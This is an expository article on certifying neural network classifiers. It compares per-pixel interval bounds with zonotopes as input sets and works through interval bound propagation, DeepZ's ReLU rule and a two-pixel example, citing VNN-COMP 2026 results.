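# Per-pixel lower and upper bounds as input sets for neural network certification, compared with zonotopes and polyhedra

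## What a certifier is given and what it must prove

A neural network certifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. In the standard case, the network is an image classifier, the set contains all images that differ slightly from one image, and the certifier tries to prove that the network assigns them all the same label. There are far too many such images to test each one. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues count more than 10^1154 images even when only 84 bright pixels of one handwritten digit can become brighter.

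A certifier is given a network f, an input set X and a property P. The network turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x). X contains all the inputs for which the guarantee should hold, and P is the set of acceptable outputs. The certifier must prove that f(x) lies in P for every x in X. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, write this as f(X) ⊆ P, where f(X) is the set of all outputs of the network on X. If the guarantee is that the label doesn't change and there are ten classes, P is defined by nine linear inequalities, which require the right class to score higher than each of the other nine.

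In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such programs, an "instance" likewise consists of a network, a specification of the inputs and the required outputs, and a timeout (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Of the three ingredients, X is the hardest to describe. The network is a file and the property is usually a short list of inequalities, but X is typically infinite and can have any shape, and it must be described with finitely many numbers before the certifier can start. The most common description gives each pixel a lower and an upper bound and allows every combination of values in between. These per-pixel bounds describe a box.

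### ReLU networks, and an example with two pixels

Much of the theory concerns feed-forward ReLU networks. ReLU is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) defines these networks as a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies ReLU to every entry of the result, except that the last layer omits the ReLU.

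Such a network is piecewise linear. If we fix which ReLUs receive a positive number and which a negative one, only weighted sums and constants remain, so the network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore splits into finitely many polyhedra (sets of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities), and the network equals one such function on each polyhedron.

Now take an image with only two pixels, x1 and x2, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. The image moves in a straight line from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2), so the left pixel brightens while the right one darkens by the same amount. Every image on the way has the form

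(0.2 + 0.6t, 0.8 − 0.6t), with t between 0 and 1.

The input set X is this segment and nothing else. The network has three hidden units and two outputs:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- s = h1, y = h2 + h3

Pixel values are never negative, so s is x1 + x2. At most one of h2 and h3 can be above zero, so y is |x1 − x2|. On the segment, s is always 1 and x1 − x2 ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, so y lies in [0, 0.6].

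Property A requires s to be at least 0.9, and property B requires y to be at most 0.7. Both hold on the segment with some margin.

### Sound and complete

A certifier is sound if it never certifies a property that is false on the input set. An unsound certifier is of little use, and VNN-COMP's scoring reflects this. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for an incorrect answer.

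Checking whether a tool is sound is difficult because nobody knows the right answer to hard instances in advance. Two of the competition's benchmarks address this. SoundnessBench contains specifications with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the standard search methods tend to miss. SAT ReLU encodes 100 random Boolean formulas as networks, half of them satisfiable and half not, so the correct verdicts are known. In the 2026 regular track, Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, including the overall winner, which had one. That count includes reporting bugs as well as wrong proofs, so it is at best a loose upper limit on failures of soundness.

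Certifiers often reason about real numbers, whereas the deployed network computes with rounded ones. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out a new version of the standard language for certification queries. They point out that the old version gave users no way to state which kind of number they meant. The two-pixel example uses exact real arithmetic throughout.

A certifier is complete if it certifies every property that is true on the input set it received. A sound but incomplete certifier can fail on a true property, so when it fails, as Li and colleagues note, either the property is false or the method is too loose to prove it.

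Completeness is possible in principle for ReLU networks because there are only finitely many linear pieces to check. Suppose the certifier receives the smallest box around the segment, in which both pixels range over [0.2, 0.8], and has to prove B. The input of h1 is always positive, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. The inputs of h2 and h3 can have either sign on the box, so these two units are unstable neurons. The certifier splits the box along the diagonal x1 = x2. Where x1 ≥ x2, y equals x1 − x2. A linear function on a polygon reaches its maximum at a corner, so the maximum of y on this half is 0.6, at (0.8, 0.2). The maximum on the other half is also 0.6, at (0.2, 0.8). Therefore y never exceeds 0.6 on the box, and B holds there.

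With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2^k such cases. Complete verification is NP-complete, and no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. The strongest tools of 2026 compute fast bounds first and split into cases only where those bounds fail. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the competition, computes bounds and never splits. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, compared with 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Not all of that gap comes from splitting, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has results on 17 benchmarks rather than 24.

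### Enclosures and abstract interpretation

The bounds that take little computation come from enclosures, which are sets in a convenient form that contain the true set and possibly more. The theory of computing with enclosures is called abstract interpretation. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in the 1970s to analyse ordinary programs, and Gehr and colleagues applied it to neural networks.

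The certifier encloses the input set X in a shape from a chosen family, such as boxes. For each layer, a rule takes the current shape and returns a new one that contains everything the layer can produce from it. The certifier then checks whether the final shape lies inside P. If it does, the property holds, because no step has dropped a possible value. If part of the shape lies outside P, the check is inconclusive, because that part may consist entirely of points that the enclosures added.

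The families differ in how much information they keep about the relations between neurons. Boxes keep none, and interval bound propagation computes a new box at each layer. Zonotopes and linear bounds both keep some. A zonotope is the set of points given by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by its own number between −1 and 1. Linear bounds consist of one linear function below each neuron's value and one above it.

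### Two places to lose precision

This procedure requires choosing a form for the input set and a form for the sets that pass through the layers. These two choices are easy to confuse, partly because one family of shapes often serves for both, as in the introductory examples of *AI2*. *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) lists them separately, as an enclosure function for the input region and a rule for each operation in the network. It does not require the input enclosure to be the smallest possible, but the regions in its own experiments have exact representations, as is usual in this literature. For example, if every pixel may vary independently within ±0.01, the input set is already a box, so representing it as one is exact.

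The segment is different. *Input loss* is the precision lost by replacing X with a larger set at the start, and *propagation loss* is the precision lost through enclosures inside the network.

Property A is an example of input loss. The smallest box around the segment contains the point (0.2, 0.2), where s is 0.4. So A is false on the box, although it is true on the segment, and no sound certifier can prove it from the box. A complete certifier would correctly report (0.2, 0.2) as a counterexample, and the user would have to notice that 0.2 + 0.2 is not 1, so the image never occurs. More computing time doesn't help. Splitting the box and checking every piece doesn't help either, because one of the pieces still contains (0.2, 0.2).

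Property B shows propagation loss. The splitting argument above established that the property holds on the whole box, so the input enclosure does not cause interval bound propagation to fail to prove it. The method finds that h2 and h3 each lie in [0, 0.6], and adds the two ranges to get y in [0, 1.2]. The value 1.2 would require x1 − x2 to be 0.6 and −0.6 at once. Boxes cannot exclude this, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls them non-relational.

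Either loss can occur without the other. Suppose the certifier receives the exact segment, computes the first weighted sums exactly, and then encloses the hidden values in a box. It gets s = 1 and proves A, but it still adds the ranges of h2 and h3, so it fails to prove B.

| Input set handed over | Sets inside the network | s | y | A (s ≥ 0.9) | B (y ≤ 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | Exact | 1 | [0, 0.6] | proved | proved |
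| Segment | Box after the hidden layer | 1 | [0, 1.2] | proved | not proved |
| Box | Exact | [0.4, 1.6] | [0, 0.6] | false on the box | proved |
| Box | Box at every layer | [0.4, 1.6] | [0, 1.2] | false on the box | not proved |

Abstract interpretation has a test for input loss, called local completeness. According to *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025), a family of shapes is "locally complete" on a particular set if enclosing the outputs of that set gives the same result as enclosing the outputs of its enclosure. "Complete" here describes a family of shapes together with a function, not a tool. For boxes and the segment, the output y passes the test because both routes give [0, 0.6]. The output s fails because the segment itself gives 1, while its enclosing box gives [0.4, 1.6]. A better rule for carrying boxes through the network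 cannot fix this, because if the best possible rule on a family of shapes is not complete, no other rule on that family is (*Elusive but Coverable*, 2026).

Two examples from Gehr and colleagues illustrate the distinction. The first has four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a linear map whose first output is 2x1 − x2. The property to prove is that this output is at least −2, which is true at all four points. Zonotopes and polyhedra can prove it but boxes cannot, which the paper correctly attributes to boxes being too imprecise. The imprecision here is entirely input loss, because the box around the four points contains (0, 3), where the output is −3, so the property is false before any propagation begins. The second example adds ReLUs and uses zonotopes, which cannot prove that the first output is at least 0. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so this loss comes entirely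 from propagation.

Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample even if it violated the input constraints by up to a small fixed tolerance. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the constraints exactly. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers made this change because relaxing the constraints changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed version, and both could count as correct.

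That rule applies to the specification as written, which may itself enclose a smaller set. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves along one axis or rotates about one by a tiny amount, such as 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. A single parameter determines the image, so the true input set is a curve. Each image has 3 × 32 × 56 = 5,376 values, and the specification gives the tools a lower and an upper bound for each value over the whole camera movement. These bounds define a box in 5,376 dimensions that contains the curve. A proof for the box also holds for the curve, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position in the range produces.

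VNN-LIB queries can describe input sets other than boxes. Simple queries list a lower and an upper bound for each input, but the grammar that Roy and colleagues define also allows sums and equations between inputs. The two-pixel segment can be written exactly as 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.8 together with x1 + x2 = 1. A certifier that extracts only the per-pixel bounds from that query uses the whole box instead, which includes points off the segment such as (0.2, 0.2).

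## Per-pixel lower and upper bounds

A box is the set of images x with l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for every pixel i, where the vectors l and u hold the lower and upper bounds. The centre m = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2 describe the same box, in which pixel i differs from m_i by at most r_i. Both descriptions take 2n numbers for n pixels. A MetaRoom image has 5,376 values, so its box takes 10,752 numbers, although the box can have 2^5376 corners.

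A box exactly describes independent, bounded noise, and it remains a box after clipping to valid pixel values. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.995 and noise of ±0.01 has the range [0.985, 1], so its centre is 0.9925 and its radius is 0.0075. The radius can differ between pixels, and a radius of zero keeps a pixel fixed. Ladner and colleagues report that the specifications in VNN-COMP's VGGNet16 benchmark range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528.

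A box is not exact if pixel values change together. Suppose a lamp adds the same amount, between 0 and 0.1, to every pixel. The true input set is a short line segment, but the box around it also contains images in which only a checkerboard of pixels has brightened. Boxes around the two-pixel segment, rotations, and the ball of all images within a given Euclidean distance of one image also contain images outside the true set.

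The smallest box around such a set uses each pixel's minimum and maximum over the set as its bounds. Each of these 2n bounds is the pixel's value in some image in the set, so tightening it would exclude that image. The box therefore gives exact bounds for each pixel and loses only the information about which pixel values occur together.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation takes a box through the network one layer at a time. An affine layer computes z = Wx + b. Write the input as x = m + e, where each e_j lies between −r_j and r_j. Then

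z_i = (Wm + b)_i + Σ_j W_ij e_j.

The sum is largest when every e_j has size r_j and the same sign as W_ij, which gives Σ_j |W_ij| r_j. Its smallest value is the negative of that. So the new box has centre Wm + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives these formulas and credits them to Gowal and colleagues, who popularized the method in 2018. The formulas require two matrix-vector products per layer, compared with one for running the network on a single image.

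ReLU is non-decreasing, so the method applies it to each neuron's lower and upper bounds. This step is exact for the box it receives, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it maps a box to a box.

In the two-pixel example, the smallest box around the segment has centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius (0.3, 0.3).

| Stage | Centre | Radius | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3 | [0.2, 0.8], [0.2, 0.8] |
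| x1 + x2, x1 − x2, x2 − x1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | [0.4, 1.6], [−0.6, 0.6], [−0.6, 0.6] |
| h1, h2, h3 | 1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | [0.4, 1.6], [0, 0.6], [0, 0.6] |
| s, y | 1, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | [0.4, 1.6], [0, 1.2] |

Every range in the second row is exact. The sum x1 + x2 reaches 1.6 at the input (0.8, 0.8), x1 − x2 reaches 0.6 at (0.8, 0.2), and x2 − x1 reaches 0.6 at (0.2, 0.8). But the box in the second row also contains the point (1.6, 0.6, 0.6), which no input produces, because the third entry is always the negative of the second. A box cannot represent that relation between entries.

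Property A (s at least 0.9) already cannot be proved from the input box. Property B (y at most 0.7) holds on the box, where the true range of y is [0, 0.6], but the bounds in the last row are too loose to prove it.

### The dependency problem

The bound of 1.2 is too high because h2 and h3 both depend on x1 − x2. Interval arithmetic has this difficulty, called the dependency problem, with any quantity that enters a calculation more than once. For x between 0 and 1, it evaluates x − x as [−1, 1] instead of 0.

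In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) build ReLU networks from a few elementary operations, which makes it easy to see where boxes lose precision. Multiplying by a constant, adding two numbers that vary independently and applying ReLU all give exact results on boxes, but copying a number does not. If x ranges over [0, 1], the pair (x, x) lies on the diagonal of a square, but the interval rule for copying returns the whole square. An affine layer uses each input once for every output, so it makes many copies.

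The error can grow with depth. For example, one layer can map (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), and a second can recover the original pair by halving the sum and difference of those outputs. Adding a constant before the ReLUs and subtracting it afterwards keeps them all active, so the two layers together return their input unchanged. If both inputs have radius r, interval bound propagation gives radius 2r after the first layer and still 2r after the second. Ten such pairs multiply the computed radius by 1,024, while the true range stays the same.

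One remedy is to split the input box and propagate each piece separately. In the example, cutting both pixel ranges at 0.5 gives four smaller squares. On the square with x1 in [0.5, 0.8] and x2 in [0.2, 0.5], x1 − x2 is never negative, so h3 is zero and y is at most 0.6. The opposite square works the same way. On the other two squares, h2 and h3 are each at most 0.3, so y ≤ 0.6 holds on all four squares, which proves B.

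Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, combines interval bound propagation with this kind of input splitting. Splitting every range once gives 2^n pieces for n inputs, so the approach suits five-input networks like those of the ACAS Xu benchmark much better than image classifiers.

Another remedy needs less computation and helps at the last layer. Certification requires only that the right class score higher than each other class, so the certifier can bound the difference between two scores directly. Suppose one score is h and the other is h − 1, with h in [0, 5]. Separate ranges for the scores, [0, 5] and [−1, 4], allow a difference as low as −4. Subtracting the two rows of weights first cancels h and gives a difference of exactly 1. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) accordingly defines the aim of interval bound propagation as a lower bound on these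 differences. This method does not help with copies of a value made in earlier layers.

### What intervals cannot certify

Mirman and colleagues prove that even for three data points on a line, no choice of network avoids the harm done by the dependency problem, although many different networks can compute the same function. Their networks have one input, and the sign of the output is the label. The input sets are intervals, so there is no input loss and every failure comes from propagation.

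The points are −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust around each of them for every radius below 1. One such classifier is 1 − |x|, which can be written as the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with the same pair of ReLUs as y in the two-pixel example. Its minimum on the interval [−a, a] is 1 − a, which is positive for every a below 1. Interval arithmetic gives each ReLU the range [0, a] and the output a lower bound of 1 − 2a, so it certifies the middle point only for radii below 0.5.

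Other networks do better. Baader, Mirman and Vechev showed in 2020 that for every continuous function there is a ReLU network that approximates it and has nearly exact interval bounds. So for any fixed radius below 1, there is a network on which intervals can certify these three points. The 2021 theorem is that no single feed-forward ReLU network lets intervals certify all three points at every radius below 1.

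The proof begins with continuity. A network that is robust for all those radii has a negative output just to the left of −1 and a positive one just to the right, so its output at −1 is zero. The same holds at 1. Mirman and colleagues then show, by working through the elementary operations one by one, that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at several points, there is a box strictly inside the smallest box around those points whose interval output already includes that value. Here this means that some interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 has an interval output that contains zero. A slightly larger interval centred on 0 still has a radius below 1, and its output contains zero too, so the certifier cannot establish that the label is +1 there. ("Strictly inside" needs some care in higher dimensions, where a box may be flat in some directions, and much of the paper's technical work goes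 into that.)

The paper also includes a small example of a robust network on which intervals fail. The network has one input and three ReLU layers, and the input intervals are [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. The interval output is [−1, 1] for all three, so it does not determine the label for any of them. After the second affine layer, two of the boxes overlap although the true sets of values don't, and the later layers cannot separate them.

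A stronger result holds for networks with a single hidden layer. The data points are now 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly +1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, intervals cannot certify all the points if there are at least 2/α + 5 of them, rounded up. This minimum is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

The reason is again a sum of absolute values. To get from +1 to −1 and back, the function must fall and then rise, each time reaching a slope of at least 1 in absolute value. A one-layer network changes its slope only by switching ReLUs on or off, and a ReLU that switches on as x increases stays on for all larger x. Towards one end of the data, many ReLUs are therefore active, and their slopes nearly cancel. The function's slope is the sum of these slopes, but the interval radius depends on the sum of their absolute values,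 which grows with the number of points.

Robust one-layer networks still exist for every finite set of labelled points on a line, and the paper constructs them from one tent-shaped bump per point. The limitation therefore comes from the interval proof, and a network needs more than one hidden layer to avoid it.

Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation of why the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, was then 60.5%, while ordinary classifiers got more than 95% of the images right. The theorems support this explanation only weakly. The three-point theorem guarantees that certification fails at some radius below half the distance between the points, but this radius may be very close to that limit. Image benchmarks use radii such as 2/255 of the brightness range, and the theorem does not rule out a network that can be certified with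 intervals at all radii of that size. The one-layer theorem does rule out certification at smaller radii, but practical image classifiers have more than one hidden layer.

### Training with interval bounds

How well intervals work depends heavily on how the network was trained. Mirman and colleagues report that, for ordinarily trained networks, intervals can certify only a small share of the images on which no attack succeeds. Li and colleagues find that certifiers either take very long on such networks or return trivial bounds.

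The loss in ordinary training depends only on the network's outputs, so among weights that produce the same outputs, it doesn't favor those with tighter interval bounds. For example, a network that must return its input x, which lies in [0, 1], can pass x through one neuron, and the interval bounds on its output are then [0, 1]. It can also compute 3x and 2x in two neurons and subtract the second from the first, which gives bounds of [−2, 3].

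Training with interval bounds propagates a box around each training image and computes the lowest score difference that the bounds allow between the right class and each other class. The loss penalises these worst-case differences. Computing the bounds involves matrix products, absolute values and ReLUs, so the usual gradient methods can optimise them. Large weights that cancel increase the loss even if the output is correct, so the gradient moves the network towards weights with less cancellation. Such a network is easier to certify because its true outputs vary less over the box and the computed bounds lie closer to the true ones.

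According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods build on interval bounds.

For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with CTRAIN, an open-source library for certified training that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* also uses. Ladner and colleagues list the results for 10,000 test images per network. With noise of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network classifies 83.54% of the images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04%. With noise of up to 8/255, a network with the same architecture classifies 57.19% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

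The certificates come from α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, so they don't show what could be proved with intervals alone. They do help explain the gap, though. On the first network, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58% of the images. Even if all of those were robust, certified accuracy would rise only to 72.62%. The remaining gap of about 11 points must come from images that the network classifies correctly but that have real counterexamples nearby, so no tighter enclosure could certify them.

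Higher ordinary accuracy does not always mean higher certified accuracy. A wider version of the same network classifies 85.37% of the images correctly, but its certified accuracy is only 60.28%, and the share of timeouts rises to 14.33%.

### Why certifiers still take boxes

Certifiers that use much more precise sets inside the network still receive most of their input sets as boxes. One reason is the standard file format for queries, VNN-LIB. In version 1.0, the typical query has one line per input, of the form

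`(assert (and (<= 0.2 X0) (<= X0 0.8)))`

followed by conditions on the outputs. Those conditions describe a violation of the property, so the certifier has to prove that no input satisfies the whole file. For an image classifier, the file requires that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Queries can join several boxes with "or", so version 1.0 also covers unions of boxes.

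The two accounts of what else version 1.0 permitted differ. Roy and colleagues, who wrote the new standard, state that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, but the competition report lists linear arithmetic constraints among the things version 1.0 could not express. Both may be right in practice, because version 1.0 had no formal grammar and each tool parsed its own variant. A query with a sum of inputs might have been legal, but its author could not rely on any particular tool to read it.

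Some benchmarks work around the format by changing the network. In LinearizeNN, the permitted output range depends on the input, so the benchmark adds a connection that copies the inputs to the output and a linear layer that evaluates the relation between them.

Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar. Besides sums and equations, it allows products of variables and any combination of conditions with "and" and "or". It also allows several inputs, conditions on hidden neurons, and queries about more than one network. Apart from a line with the version number, this is a complete query for the two-pixel segment and property A:

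```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (== (+ X[0] X[1]) 1.0))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.9))
```

The first two assertions bound the left pixel, the third fixes the sum of both pixels, and the last negates A. Numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is x1 and Y[0] is s. No input satisfies all four assertions, so the property holds. The new grammar also allows products, so it can describe a round ball exactly with a sum of squares.

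Tools do not have to support such sets, even though the format permits them. Roy and colleagues let a tool declare which features it supports, so that developers can adopt the new version without adding support for non-linear arithmetic or multiple networks. In the 2026 competition, tools handled most of the version 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered an unknown construct. Every benchmark in the regular track comes in both versions. Four benchmarks, all in the extended track, come only in version 2.0, and they account for 200 of the 3,618 instances.

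Ladner and colleagues reprint the tools' own descriptions, which differ on this point. SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples by sampling, uses a theorem prover to extract input bounds from the query and then uses those bounds to place its samples. PyRAT propagates zonotopes. Its developers extended it to version 2.0 and credit the zonotopes for its ability to handle the new relations between inputs.

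A tighter set can also be harder to compute than a box. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers for sentences, which a language model first turns into vectors. The input set should contain the vectors of all rephrasings of a sentence, so the natural choice is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. Computing this hull precisely enough is infeasible in high dimensions, so earlier work used boxes. The safeNLP benchmark, which came out of this research, also uses the smallest box around the vectors, in 30 dimensions.

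Most points in such a box correspond to no sentence, but Casadio and colleagues found that sets built from rephrasings were easier to verify than cubes of one fixed size and contained more unseen sentences with the same meaning. They attribute this partly to better volume and partly to better shape. They improve the shape further by rotating the box to fit the points more closely. The rotated box is generally not a box in the original coordinates, because the range allowed for one coordinate depends on the values of the others.

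## Zonotopes

A zonotope with centre c and generators g1, …, gp is the set of all points

c + ε1 g1 + … + εp gp, with every coefficient εj between −1 and 1.

If the generators form the columns of a matrix G, this shortens to c + Gε. The coefficients vary independently, but one generator can change many pixels at once, so a zonotope can represent pixels that change together.

A box is a special case of a zonotope, with centre m and one generator for each pixel. The generator for pixel i has r_i in position i and zeros elsewhere. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a box as a zonotope with a diagonal generator matrix.

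The straight segment between two images a and b needs only one generator. Its centre is (a + b)/2 and its generator is (b − a)/2, so ε = −1 gives a and ε = 1 gives b. The two-pixel segment is

(0.5, 0.5) + ε (0.3, −0.3).

The two pixels add up to 1 for every ε, so there is no input loss. For a MetaRoom image, this description takes 10,752 numbers, as many as the box.

The sums of a point from one zonotope and a point from another form a zonotope, whose centre is the sum of the two centres and whose generators are those of both. The lamp that brightens every pixel by the same amount, between 0 and 0.1, corresponds to one generator with 0.05 in every entry. If the camera also adds independent noise of ±0.01, we append one axis-aligned generator per pixel, and the zonotope still describes the possible images exactly.

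Many sets cannot be represented exactly by a zonotope. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, which excludes triangles, because reversing the signs of all coefficients turns c + Gε into c − Gε. Every zonotope is also convex, which excludes the bent chains of segments that clipping can produce. Suppose the lamp shines on two pixels with brightness 0.5 and 0.95. The second pixel reaches 1 halfway through and stays there while the first keeps brightening, so the path bends. Some sets that are both symmetric and convex are still not zonotopes. For example, if the absolute changes to three pixels can add up to at most a fixed amount, the allowed changes form an octahedron. Its faces are triangles, but every face of a zonotope must itself be a zonotope.

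Every bounded set has a smallest enclosing box, which is one advantage of boxes over zonotopes. There is often no smallest enclosing zonotope. In the two-pixel example, (h2, h3) follows the chain from (0, 0.6) to (0, 0) to (0.6, 0). The square with side 0.6 and the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.6, 0) and (0.6, −0.6) both contain this chain. They have the same area, and neither contains the other. Their intersection is a triangle, which isn't a zonotope.

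### Affine layers and bounds

An affine layer maps c + Gε to

W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

The result is exactly the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. This formula keeps the signs of W, which let terms cancel, whereas interval bound propagation uses |W| and loses them. For the earlier pair of layers, which computes a sum and a difference and then recovers the original values, the product of the weight matrices is the identity, so the generators come back unchanged. Ten such pairs multiply the interval radius by 1,024 but do not enlarge the zonotope.

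Each layer needs one matrix-vector product for the centre and one for each generator. A segment has one generator, so it needs two products in the first layer, the same as interval bound propagation. A box over 5,376 pixel values needs little computation in the first layer, because its generator matrix is diagonal and only rescales the columns of W, but the second layer needs at least 5,377 products.

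The range of a linear function a·z over a zonotope has a simple formula:

a·c ± Σ_j |a·g_j|.

The maximum occurs when every coefficient has magnitude 1 and the same sign as a·g_j. Jordan and colleagues print the formula for the minimum with a plus sign, which gives the maximum. The certifier uses this support function to find each neuron's range and, at the end, to check the property, which takes nine evaluations when there are ten classes.

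### DeepZ's rule for an unstable ReLU

If a neuron's input is never negative on the zonotope, ReLU leaves it unchanged. If the input is never positive, the certifier sets the neuron's centre entry and its row of the generator matrix to zero. Both steps are exact. A neuron is unstable if its input range [l, u] satisfies l < 0 < u. It requires an approximation because applying ReLU to it generally produces a set that is not a zonotope.

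*AI2* handled this case with a general operation for merging zonotopes. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues criticised that operation as slow and imprecise. Their tool, DeepZ, replaced it with a rule applied to one neuron at a time.

The rule approximates ReLU(x) by a line λx, with a slope λ between 0 and 1, plus an error. For negative x the error is −λx, which falls from −λl to 0 as x rises from l to 0. For positive x it is (1 − λ)x, which rises from 0 to (1 − λ)u. So the error lies between 0 and the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. A steeper line increases the first of these and reduces the second, and the larger one is smallest when they are equal:

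−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The error then lies between 0 and −ul/(u − l). To write this interval as a centre plus a multiple of a new coefficient, we take half its length,

μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

and replace the neuron's output by

λx + μ + μ ε_new.

The output keeps the old generators, with their coefficients scaled by λ, so it stays linked to the other neurons. The shift of the centre and the size of the new generator are both μ.

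In the plane of x and ReLU(x), the rule encloses the bent graph in a parallelogram. Singh and colleagues prove that this slope gives the parallelogram with the smallest area, but it isn't the best choice for every property. The parallelogram reaches down to λl, so the zonotope contains negative outputs, which ReLU never produces. Slope 0 gives the same interval as the interval rule, [0, u]. This has a better lower bound but discards every relation with the other neurons. Choosing the slope to minimise the volume of the whole zonotope would take too much computation, according to Singh and colleagues, and would no longer treat neurons separately.

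*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows how much the size of μ affects the computed output range. The network computes ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) for inputs between 0 and 1. The second ReLU has input range [−1, 1], so DeepZ's rule gives μ = 0.25. The example uses μ = 0.5, which is still sound, and obtains the output range [0, 3]. With μ = 0.25 the range is [0, 2.5], and the true range is [0, 2].

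DeepZ also covers the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh. For both, the slope is the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u. To account for rounding, DeepZ replaces each coefficient with a tiny interval that contains the exact value.

### The two-pixel example

With the segment as input, the first affine layer gives

- x1 + x2 = 1
- x1 − x2 = 0.6 ε1
- x2 − x1 = −0.6 ε1

The generator disappears from the first line because its two entries cancel. The first ReLU is stable, so s = 1 exactly and property A holds. The other two have input range [−0.6, 0.6], so their slope is 0.5 and μ = 0.36/2.4 = 0.15:

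- h2 = 0.3 ε1 + 0.15 + 0.15 ε2
- h3 = −0.3 ε1 + 0.15 + 0.15 ε3

The sum of h2 and h3 is y = 0.3 + 0.15 ε2 + 0.15 ε3, which lies in [0, 0.6], so property B holds too. The proof works because the certifier adds the expressions before it computes a range, so the ε1 terms cancel. The separate ranges of h2 and h3 are each [−0.3, 0.6].

If the input is the box, it has two generators, (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), so x1 − x2 is 0.3 ε1 − 0.3 ε2. Its range is again [−0.6, 0.6], and these terms also cancel in y.

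| Input | Input generators | s | y | A (s ≥ 0.9) | B (y ≤ 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 1 | 1 | [0, 0.6] | proved | proved |
| Box | 2 | [0.4, 1.6] | [0, 0.6] | false on the box | proved |

Zonotopes thus avoid the propagation loss that prevented intervals from proving B. They cannot undo the input loss in the second row.

Even when the input set is the segment, the zonotope is no longer exact at the hidden layer. It contains the point h2 = h3 = 0.3, although at least one of the two is zero for every input. The range of y is still correct because the segment is symmetric about x1 = x2. On the shorter segment from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.2), x1 − x2 runs from −0.2 to 0.6 and the two slopes are 0.25 and 0.75. The rule then gives y a range of [−0.1, 0.6] instead of [0, 0.6].

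### The growing number of generators

Each unstable neuron adds a generator because its error needs its own coefficient. If h2 and h3 shared one new coefficient with opposite signs, those terms would also cancel, and y would come out as exactly 0.3. The certifier would then be unsound, because y is 0.6 at both ends of the segment. In this example the two errors happen to be equal, so one shared coefficient with the same sign would be correct, but DeepZ treats neurons one at a time and doesn't check for equal errors.

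A segment that passes through 500 unstable neurons in the first hidden layer enters the second with 501 generators, and every later layer can add more. For each neuron, DeepZ's rule takes time proportional to the number of generators, and the next weight matrix multiplies every generator.

Generator reduction limits this growth. The certifier picks some generators and replaces them with the smallest box that contains everything they can contribute. The box's radius in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the replaced generators' entries. For a layer of n neurons, this leaves at most n axis-aligned generators plus the ones the certifier kept. The new set contains the old one, so the proof remains sound.

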